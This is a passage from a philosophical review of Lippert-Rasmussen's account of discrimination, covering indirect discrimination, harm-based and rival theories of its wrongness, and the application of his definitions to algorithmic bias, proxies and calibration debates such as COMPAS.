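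Eidelson denies that indirect discrimination is a separate category. As Cossette-Lefebvre explains, he thinks some supposed cases are direct discrimination that happens earlier, when people make the rules. For example, the novelist Anatole France mocked laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, and legislators who pass such laws have probably given the interests of the poor too little weight. The remaining cases may be unjust distributions, but Eidelson does not regard them as discrimination.

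Cossette-Lefebvre replies with an example that Hellman based on a real legal case. A company used to reserve its better jobs for white workers. When the law ended this, the company opened every job to everyone but kept its old rule of favouring those with most seniority in each type of job, so white workers kept their advantage. The rule need not reflect any bias, yet it reproduces the effects of segregation, and calling the result merely an unequal distribution seems to leave something out. This is a good reply to Eidelson, but it supports the book's historical condition better than Cossette-Lefebvre's own view, since the earlier segregation is what makes the seniority rule look discriminatory.

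### Lippert-Rasmussen's later doubts

The definitions in Lippert-Rasmussen's later articles omit the historical condition. *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* (2014) uses a more common definition, on which a practice indirectly discriminates if it disadvantages a group disproportionately without targeting the group or aiming to disadvantage it. The word "disproportionately" is meant to exclude cases such as requiring doctors to have a medical degree. He notes in 2023 that this requirement excludes relatively more black Americans than others, but that dropping it would do patients much greater harm. He also acknowledges that the word builds a moral weighing of benefits and burdens into the definition. Indirect discrimination is then no longer the kind of morally neutral notion the book set out to define.

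The 2014 article gives three reasons to doubt that indirect discrimination is unjust in itself. The first is that the disadvantage is usually local. Suppose that language tests keep many immigrants out of humanities degrees, so they study law, medicine or engineering instead and end up better off than everyone else. If justice concerns how people's lives go overall, the tests are not unjust to them. Someone could reply, in the spirit of the philosopher Michael Walzer, that each kind of good has its own principle of just distribution. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that these principles often do not require equal shares, and that university places, for example, should go to people on merit.

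Second, claims about indirect discrimination compare groups, while justice concerns individuals. His 2023 article illustrates the difficulty with the example of a department that gives 60 men a pay rise of 10,000 each and 40 women a rise of 100,000 each. More men benefit, but women receive 4 million of the 4.6 million total. If the women were already well paid and the men were not, it is even harder to say which group the rules disadvantage.

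The third reason is that a disproportionate disadvantage is a gap between groups, which can be closed by making the better-off group worse off while helping nobody. Anyone who thinks the gap is unjust in itself must say that closing it this way would be an improvement in at least one respect. Strict egalitarians accept that, but many liberals who oppose indirect discrimination do not.

Lippert-Rasmussen returned to the subject in *Why 'Indirect Discrimination' Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept* (2022). He does not conclude that governments should stop prohibiting indirect discrimination, because sensible laws forbid many things that are not wrong in themselves. His arguments are also consistent with the view that much indirect discrimination is unjust because of whom it harms and how badly. In the book, he explains the wrongness of discrimination in general in the same way,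 by whom it harms and how badly.

### The harm-based account and its rivals

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in a suitable alternative situation without it (pp. 154–155). He combines this with desert-prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to people who are worse off and more deserving. Denying a job to someone poor and deserving is therefore worse, other things being equal, than denying it to someone rich and undeserving. Hellman points out that, on this account, there is no distinctive wrong of discrimination, although Lippert-Rasmussen can still recognise the particular harms it tends to cause, such as stigma.

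A rival account holds that discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's mental state. Larry Alexander once argued that treating people badly because one mistakenly judges them to have less moral worth is wrong whatever the effects. Lippert-Rasmussen asks why this mistake should matter more than a mistake about, for example, what people deserve. He also compares two scientists who perform equally painful experiments on animals for a small human benefit, in a case where animals in fact have the same moral status as humans. One scientist reasonably but wrongly believes that animals have a lower status, while the other knows that their status is equal and experiments on them anyway. Only the first acts on a false belief about moral worth, but if either acts worse, it is surely the second.

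Eidelson, who thinks discrimination can be wrong because it is disrespectful, answers that both scientists disrespect the animals by giving their interests too little weight, and that the second also shows contempt. Thomsen's *No Disrespect* reports Lippert-Rasmussen's response, in which two scientists experiment on people, mainly to conform. Both reasonably but wrongly believe that Yorks have a lower moral status than Lancasters. One experiments on Yorks and the other on Lancasters. The second shows contempt because she acts against her own view of her subjects' status, but it is unclear that she acts worse. Thomsen concludes that disrespect reflects badly on a person's character without making the act itself wrong. These cases weaken Eidelson's account but don't refute it, because they are so unlike everyday discrimination and reactions to them are so uncertain.

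The other rival, which Hellman and Thomas Scanlon defend in different versions, holds that discrimination is wrong because of what it expresses. On this view, racial segregation was wrong because it marked black people as inferior. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that it is unclear what an act has to express. Laws that reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples may express that gay unions are inferior, but probably not that gay people have less moral worth. If wrongful discrimination must deny people's equal worth, the theory does not cover such laws. If something less is enough, the theory no longer rests on a principle that nearly everyone accepts. Hellman calls this "an insightful critique" of her view.

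### Discrimination that harms nobody

The harm-based account faces an obvious difficulty with victims who end up better off, such as Jews whose employers in Nazi Germany drove them to emigrate. In one version of the case, a university head discriminates against a Jewish employee over promotion. The employee's disadvantage in promotion makes the act discriminatory, but a defender of the account still has to explain why it is wrong if the employee ends up better off overall.

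Lippert-Rasmussen considers several answers. One is that the happy outcome was a coincidence that the university head had no reason to expect. Another is that the right comparison may be with a world in which nobody discriminated from then on, or in which everyone acted permissibly. A third is that the employee also suffered a local harm, since he wanted the promotion. Richard Arneson, who defends a similar account, adds that a single act can help sustain a system that does great harm.

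In *Harmless Discrimination* (2015), Adam Slavny and Tom Parr describe a case designed to rule out these answers. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, does not want to be around students with dark skin. Having read *Born Free and Equal?*, she believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she secretly arranges extra places at Oxford for everyone she rejects on racist grounds. The applicants do not mind which university they attend, and nobody else loses a place. Slavny and Parr think she still acts wrongly.

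The rejected applicants lose a place at Cambridge, which might count as a local harm, so Slavny and Parr add cases without such a loss. In one, a teacher gives her class undeserved detentions but spares pupils from ethnic minorities because she dislikes their company. This example is doubtful, because she treats the minority pupils better than the others, and discrimination against them would require treating them worse.

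Another case is a bigger problem for the harm-based account. A member of a firm votes against a job applicant because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. Lippert-Rasmussen can hardly deny that this is discrimination, since he says in his 2014 article that a homophobic employer who rejects a gay applicant discriminates directly, even if he then has to hire him because the preferred candidate withdraws. But if the vote harms nobody and creates no risk of harm, the account implies that it is not wrong, however badly it reflects on the voter.

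Thomsen is willing to accept verdicts of this kind. He suspects that Helen's conduct seems wrong for other reasons, such as her breach of professional duty, the risk of offence or segregation, and her bad character. To test this, he imagines that Helen has no racial prejudice and steers dark-skinned applicants to Oxford, which they prefer, to win a drunken bet that she can subvert admissions along racial lines. Thomsen finds this about as bad as the original case, although he thinks it involves no disrespect. It may still involve disrespect, because sorting applicants by race for a bet is arguably a way of not taking them seriously, even if it leaves them better off.

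Ferracioli raises the opposite problem, that the theory might require harmful discrimination. She imagines a society that bars women from full-time work, and where children, elderly people and disabled people receive better care and lead better lives as a result. If this produced the most moral value, Lippert-Rasmussen's theory would require it, and he accepts that discrimination can be morally required in such circumstances (p. 174). Ferracioli thinks that morality forbids making women second-class citizens, whatever the benefits to others.

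Any real society would probably do better to pay carers properly or to have both sexes share the work, but this does not answer the objection in principle. A better reply is that Ferracioli's target is consequentialism, the view that people should always bring about the best outcome. As Thomsen notes, the harm-based account does not depend on that view. Someone can hold that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does and that some harms are impermissible however much good they bring. To say this, Lippert-Rasmussen would have to give up part of his wider moral theory, but not his explanation of why discrimination is wrong.

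Another objection to the harm-based account is that discrimination wrongs every member of the victim's group. When a committee turns down a woman because a colleague says women lack the nerve for the job, other women in the room may feel that he has wronged them too, though not as badly as her. On the harm-based account, they are right only if the incident leaves them worse off. It often will, by discouraging them or making others take them less seriously. When it does not, Lippert-Rasmussen could say that their anger is a fitting response to the man's character.

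Under the book's definition, an employer who rejects women out of hatred and hides it behind a convincing excuse discriminates, because his motive is enough. This is more natural than the conclusion that follows from the alternative, which defines discrimination as a double wrong: unfair treatment of one person and a public insult to her group. Under that definition, the employer does not discriminate, because he has not publicly insulted anyone.

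In *Wrongful Discrimination*, published in November 2025, Lippert-Rasmussen compares three accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He finds that each can explain some standard cases of direct discrimination, but all three do less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and discrimination by algorithms. He now calls the prospects of any single account "bleak", and so no longer expects harm alone to explain every case. He can still keep his generic and group notions of discrimination, because neither depends on a theory of what makes it wrong.

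## How the definitions are used in work on algorithmic bias

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, interview or release. Developers usually train these models on past cases to estimate from a person's recorded features how likely they are to repay a loan, do a job well or commit another crime. Lippert-Rasmussen wrote *Born Free and Equal?* before most of the research on bias in these systems, and chiefly with human agents in mind. Researchers who have since applied his definition to models tend to keep the generic conditions and drop or rewrite those that fit software badly.

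### Models without motives

In the book, people discriminate directly only if the victim's group is part of their motivating reason. A model has no reasons, so it seems that it either never discriminates directly or does so only when the people who build or use it have that motive. Thomsen rejects both options in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*. His definition is "loosely based" on Lippert-Rasmussen's, but it counts laws, policies and software as agents and requires only that group membership be a suitable cause of the worse treatment.

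Thomsen imagines four systems that an employer might train to screen job applicants. Two use gender as an input. The other two instead use proxies, which are features such as height that predict job performance in this setting only because they correlate with gender. The employer either wants to avoid hiring women or does not know that the system will disadvantage them. The table shows how three views classify each system.

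| Input | Employer's aim | View 1: any sexist motive makes it direct | View 2: the motive must lead to using gender itself | Thomsen: only the input matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | To avoid hiring women | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Proxies | To avoid hiring women | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Gender | Not discriminatory | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
| Proxies | Not discriminatory | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |

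Thomsen finds it very strange to classify a system by its designer's intentions, because two systems with the same inputs and weights sort applicants in the same way, whatever the employer hoped for. An employer who wants to exclude women does discriminate directly when he chooses the inputs, but Thomsen treats that choice as an act separate from the system's sorting. For example, a sexist employer might favour certain schools and hobbies because he associates them with men, but if his information is out of date, the resulting policy may not disadvantage women.

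The two views that Thomsen rejects require an objectionable mental state, but the book's definition does not. He and Lippert-Rasmussen disagree instead about an employer who includes gender in a model without realising what effect it will have. Thomsen's position is stronger, because a model that lowers an applicant's score when her file lists her as "female" has little in common with an ordinary height rule. Lippert-Rasmussen's 2023 wording, which drops motivating reasons, comes closer to Thomsen's verdict, but to reach it he would have to count reading a database entry as perceiving someone's group.

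Thomsen uses two deliberately unrealistic models to show that group membership can influence outcomes more in indirect discrimination than in direct discrimination. Many people think direct discrimination is worse, perhaps because they assume the opposite. The first model adds together gender (coded 0 for men and 1 for women, with a weight of 2) and a neutral feature (scaled from 0 to 1, with a weight of 100). Being a woman changes the score by 2 points, which a difference of 0.02 in the neutral feature cancels out. The second model replaces gender with a proxy, also scaled from 0 to 1, on which women tend to have higher values, and gives it a weight of 5,000. A difference of 0.02 in the proxy changes the score by 100 points, as much as the neutral feature's entire range. Gender may therefore hardly ever change a decision in the first model, which discriminates directly, while the proxy may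 settle nearly every decision in the second, which discriminates indirectly.

The example shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common. Thomsen concedes that if two models predict the same outcome as accurately as possible, neither will give a suitably scaled proxy more weight than gender. Still, anyone who thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does has reason to look at a model's weights before considering how the discrimination is labelled.

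### Non-direct discrimination

On Thomsen's view, a developer can turn direct discrimination into indirect discrimination by deleting gender from a model's inputs. This is awkward because the remaining features may together identify almost every woman, in which case hardly any decision changes.

In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that some clear instances of discrimination are neither direct nor indirect. They call these "non-direct discrimination" and include important types of algorithmic discrimination and some cases of implicit bias among them.

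The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with a perfect proxy, a feature that everyone in a group has and nobody outside it has. Suppose that every woman is shorter than 5′10″, every man is at least that tall, and an employer fires everyone below that height. The decision is hard to call direct discrimination because it does not represent anyone as a woman. But it is also hard to group with rules that merely affect women more often, because it removes every woman and no man, just as an explicit rule against women would.

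How persuasive this is depends on how indirect discrimination is defined. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's 2014 definition, which has no historical condition, the height rule looks like an extreme case of indirect discrimination, not a new kind of discrimination. The book's definition requires a history of direct discrimination, which the women in this imagined world may not have suffered. The rule would then be neither direct nor indirect discrimination, but the same would be true of many rules that use imperfect proxies, so the gap would not arise because the proxy is perfect.

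The encyclopedia also sets out a reading of "because" that leaves no gap between direct and indirect discrimination. A trait must causally explain the disadvantage, and the discrimination is direct if that explanation includes a representation of the trait and indirect if it does not. The height rule is therefore indirect. Defenders of the third category can object that this puts the height rule in the same category as a diploma requirement that excludes somewhat more black applicants than white ones. But one category can contain both mild and drastic cases, as Thomsen's weights illustrate.

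Lawyers have tended instead to stretch direct discrimination. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), UK law has generally treated the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only when the proxy has an "exact correspondence" with a protected characteristic, as pregnancy has with being female. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, argue that direct discrimination in EU law can also cover algorithms whose proxies are inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The label matters in court because indirect discrimination has an "objective justification" defence and direct discrimination generally does not. A third legal category, alongside direct and indirect discrimination, would need its own rule about justification.

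Pregnancy is not a perfect proxy for being a woman in the philosophers' sense, since most women are not pregnant at any given time. The legal example requires only that everyone the rule disadvantages belongs to the group. A perfect proxy also requires that the rule disadvantages everyone in the group. Most people would surely call firing a worker for being pregnant sex discrimination, which suggests that the additional requirement is not essential.

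Definitions of a proxy also vary. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a technical paper on detecting proxies, points out that postcodes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected characteristic. It discusses a US Federal Reserve definition under which a proxy predicts the outcome *only* through its association with a group. The paper objects that the same feature could then be a proxy in one prediction task but not another, and that the definition ignores how closely the feature tracks the group overall.

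However, dependence on the task may be an advantage for classifying discrimination. In another article, *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen notes that height correlates with both gender and skill at basketball. Suppose that the employer in the perfect-proxy world is recruiting basketball players. Height still identifies every woman, but he would want tall players even if men and women were equally tall. It seems wrong to put his rule in the same category as a model that uses height only to pick out women. Non-direct discrimination would be a more convincing category if it required that a feature affect the decision only because of the group it identifies. The category would then also include many imperfect proxies.

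The link with implicit bias is harder to see. In the shooter experiments, participants perceive a man's race, and this affects them without becoming one of their reasons for acting. Nobody needs to notice anyone's sex to apply the height rule. The two cases may have little in common except that neither fits the older categories, in which case "non-direct" is a name for whatever those categories leave out.

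### Groups without social meaning

In the examples so far, the people at a disadvantage have been women or members of another salient group. But models can also sort people into groups that matter to nobody outside the system. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that has lost money on 5% of its customers in one postcode area and therefore demands a deposit of 1,000 euros from everyone there. If most residents belong to an ethnic minority, the company may disadvantage that minority by accident. If most do not, the customers who always paid their bills still have a complaint, but it isn't about ethnicity.

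Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, examines classifications that do not correlate with any legally protected group. Some of these "algorithmic groups" are easy to understand, such as dog owners and video gamers. Others consist of people who share a pattern of clicks or mouse movements that has no name. Wachter argues that such groups are very unlikely to be socially salient. They may also be short-lived, so membership does not follow people from school to work as gender does.

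Wachter calls Lippert-Rasmussen's version of salience "rather strict" because, as she reads it, members of the group and of the contrasting groups must be aware of their membership. She cites a passage on page 34 of the book that says, among other things, that it is evident whether someone belongs to a group. But the definition on page 30, which she also quotes, concerns *perceived* membership and does not require the victim to know about it. If officials persecuted a man for Jewish ancestry he had never heard of, he would plainly be a victim of discrimination against a salient group.

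Her conclusion mostly holds without the awareness requirement. Nobody perceives people as members of a group defined by mouse movements, and being known to own a dog affects few areas of life. But her examples also include single parents and poor people, who are arguably salient because how others perceive them affects their housing, work and dealings with officials.

On the book's definition, worse treatment of most algorithmic groups is generic discrimination but not group discrimination. Such treatment may still be impermissible. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that the admissions officer who favours people from Omaha acts unjustly, and a bank that refuses loans because of mouse movements might too. Wachter argues that algorithmic groups deserve legal protection, because people cannot plan their lives around criteria they cannot see or control. She calls this "artificial immutability". People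 can choose whether to own a dog, for example, but they cannot use that choice to improve their chances of a loan if they do not know that the lender counts dog ownership against them.

US law protects people with genetic predispositions to disease from discrimination by employers and health insurers. Wachter also cites the book for the view that these people should not have this protection, since they are not a salient group. The definition alone cannot support that view, because a law can sensibly forbid acts that are not group discrimination.

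Algorithms weaken one defence of the salience condition, that someone rejected for an odd trait such as attached ear lobes can expect fair treatment elsewhere. If many employers, landlords and lenders bought the same scoring system, an applicant whose pattern of clicks scored badly could be refused by all of them. Membership of the group with that pattern would then matter across a wide range of settings, even though no human perceived it. Lippert-Rasmussen could keep his definition and call this a serious injustice of another kind, or he could count classification by software as perception. The second choice would better serve the condition's purpose of picking out treatment that people face across many parts of their lives.

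Thomsen treats the book's definition as a starting point that he can adjust to the problem at hand. He leaves out the salience condition in both of his articles on algorithms for "strictly pragmatic" reasons, and he says that his analysis is compatible with restricting discrimination to particular groups. *Three lessons* uses a morally neutral definition, on which discrimination need not be bad. The article on indirect discrimination uses a moralised one, although Thomsen doubts that this is generally the best approach.

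Other papers rely on Lippert-Rasmussen even less. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) cites his 2006 article on salience as background, but proposes that researchers look beyond discrimination and measure conditions such as school funding and pollution, which can hold back everyone in a neighbourhood whatever their race. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) cites the same article for the claim that discrimination is comparative, and compares how a model treats similar people inside and outside a protected group. That method depends on a comparison like the one in condition (ii), but nearly any comparative definition would serve as well.

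### Who ends up worse off

Condition (ii) requires worse treatment, and a prediction by itself may not treat anyone worse. Thomsen describes a system that uses gender and ethnicity to diagnose a dangerous disease more accurately. In an ordinary hospital, patients who test positive receive treatment and everyone benefits. In a racist and sexist dystopia, the authorities kill women and members of ethnic minorities who test positive. The system produces the same diagnoses in both places. Thomsen suggests that it discriminates *between* groups, and that discrimination *against* a group happens when someone uses the results. This view is less plausible for a system that rejects job applicants automatically, because its output is already a decision.

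Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, also make the use of a prediction decisive, and unusually they apply all five of the book's conditions. Their subject is a dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Critics objected that it wrongly rated black offenders as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were roughly calibrated between groups. Between-group calibration means that

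P(Y = y | A = a, R = r) = P(Y = y | R = r), for all values of r, a and y,

where Y is the outcome, A is the person's group and R is the score. In words, people with the same score have the same probability of reoffending, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that 100 people have a score of 0.8 and that 80 of them reoffend. The score looks accurate, but if 81 of the 100 are men and all 80 reoffenders are among them, it means something very different for men and for women. When groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, no tool can have both between-group calibration and equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

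Loi and Heitz define unfairness as discrimination in the book's sense. They describe one case in which a lack of calibration is unfair and one in which it is not. In the first, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation system whose scores are supposed to give the probability that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If they have probability *p* of enjoying a film, watching it has an expected value of 2*p* − 1, so they should watch it only if *p* is above 0.5. If all probabilities are equally common, this rule gives them an average value of 0.25 per recommendation.

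The scores are accurate for Ann and all other women, but not for Bob. If his scores were 0.2 too high, he would watch every film with a true probability above 0.3, and his average would fall to 0.21. Equal error rates would not remove the problem. Men and women might watch equally many films that they should have skipped, but if the men's had a probability of about 0.1 and the women's about 0.4, the men would lose four times as much from each mistake. Loi and Heitz conclude that the system discriminates against Bob, because many acts of this type would make men worse off relative to women, as condition (v) requires.

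This verdict depends on generous readings of two conditions. The system presumably has no motivating reason to give men bad advice, so condition (iii) must be read as concerning what explains the bad advice. Poor film recommendations would not leave men worse off than women overall, so condition (v) holds only if it is enough that men's position worsens relative to women's. On that reading, reserving bus seats for disabled passengers also discriminates against able-bodied passengers.

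In the second case, a judge uses a prediction of high or low risk to decide whether to grant parole. The judge has no prejudice, and the prediction has equal false positive and false negative rates for men and women, so it cannot also be calibrated between them. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Among people who would not have reoffended, the same proportion of men and women are kept in prison, so neither sex is worse off. Condition (v) is therefore not met, so the judge does not discriminate.

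The result depends on how one counts the harm. Suppose that 80 of every 100 women and 60 of every 100 men would not reoffend, and that the judge wrongly keeps a tenth of these women and a tenth of these men in prison. The judge then wrongly imprisons 8 of every 100 women but only 6 of every 100 men, so women as a whole suffer more. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this in a footnote and show that the judge could instead equalise the average harm across *all* men and women, still without calibration. Their main conclusion still holds, but equal error rates no longer explain why the judge's practice is fair.

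The way the judge achieves equality raises a more serious difficulty. Loi and Heitz describe one method, which applies different thresholds for men and women to calibrated risk scores. If men reoffend more often, the threshold will typically be stricter for women, and a woman may stay in prison with a score at which a man would go free. She is treated worse because she is a woman, so the first four conditions hold. Whether condition (v) holds depends on the "relevant type" of act. The act could be described as using the two thresholds for everyone, which may leave the sexes equally well off, or as keeping women in prison at scores that would free men, which would not if judges did it often. As in the love story, the definition does not settle which description to use.

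Lippert-Rasmussen also denies that fairness requires calibration, but on different grounds. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. This argument avoids the problem of describing the judge's act, because it relies on consistency rather than on condition (v). Its weak point is the appeal to what people now think about hiring. Few employers score candidates in a way that anyone could check for calibration, and people might object if they learned that the same interview rating predicted good work from men but not from women.
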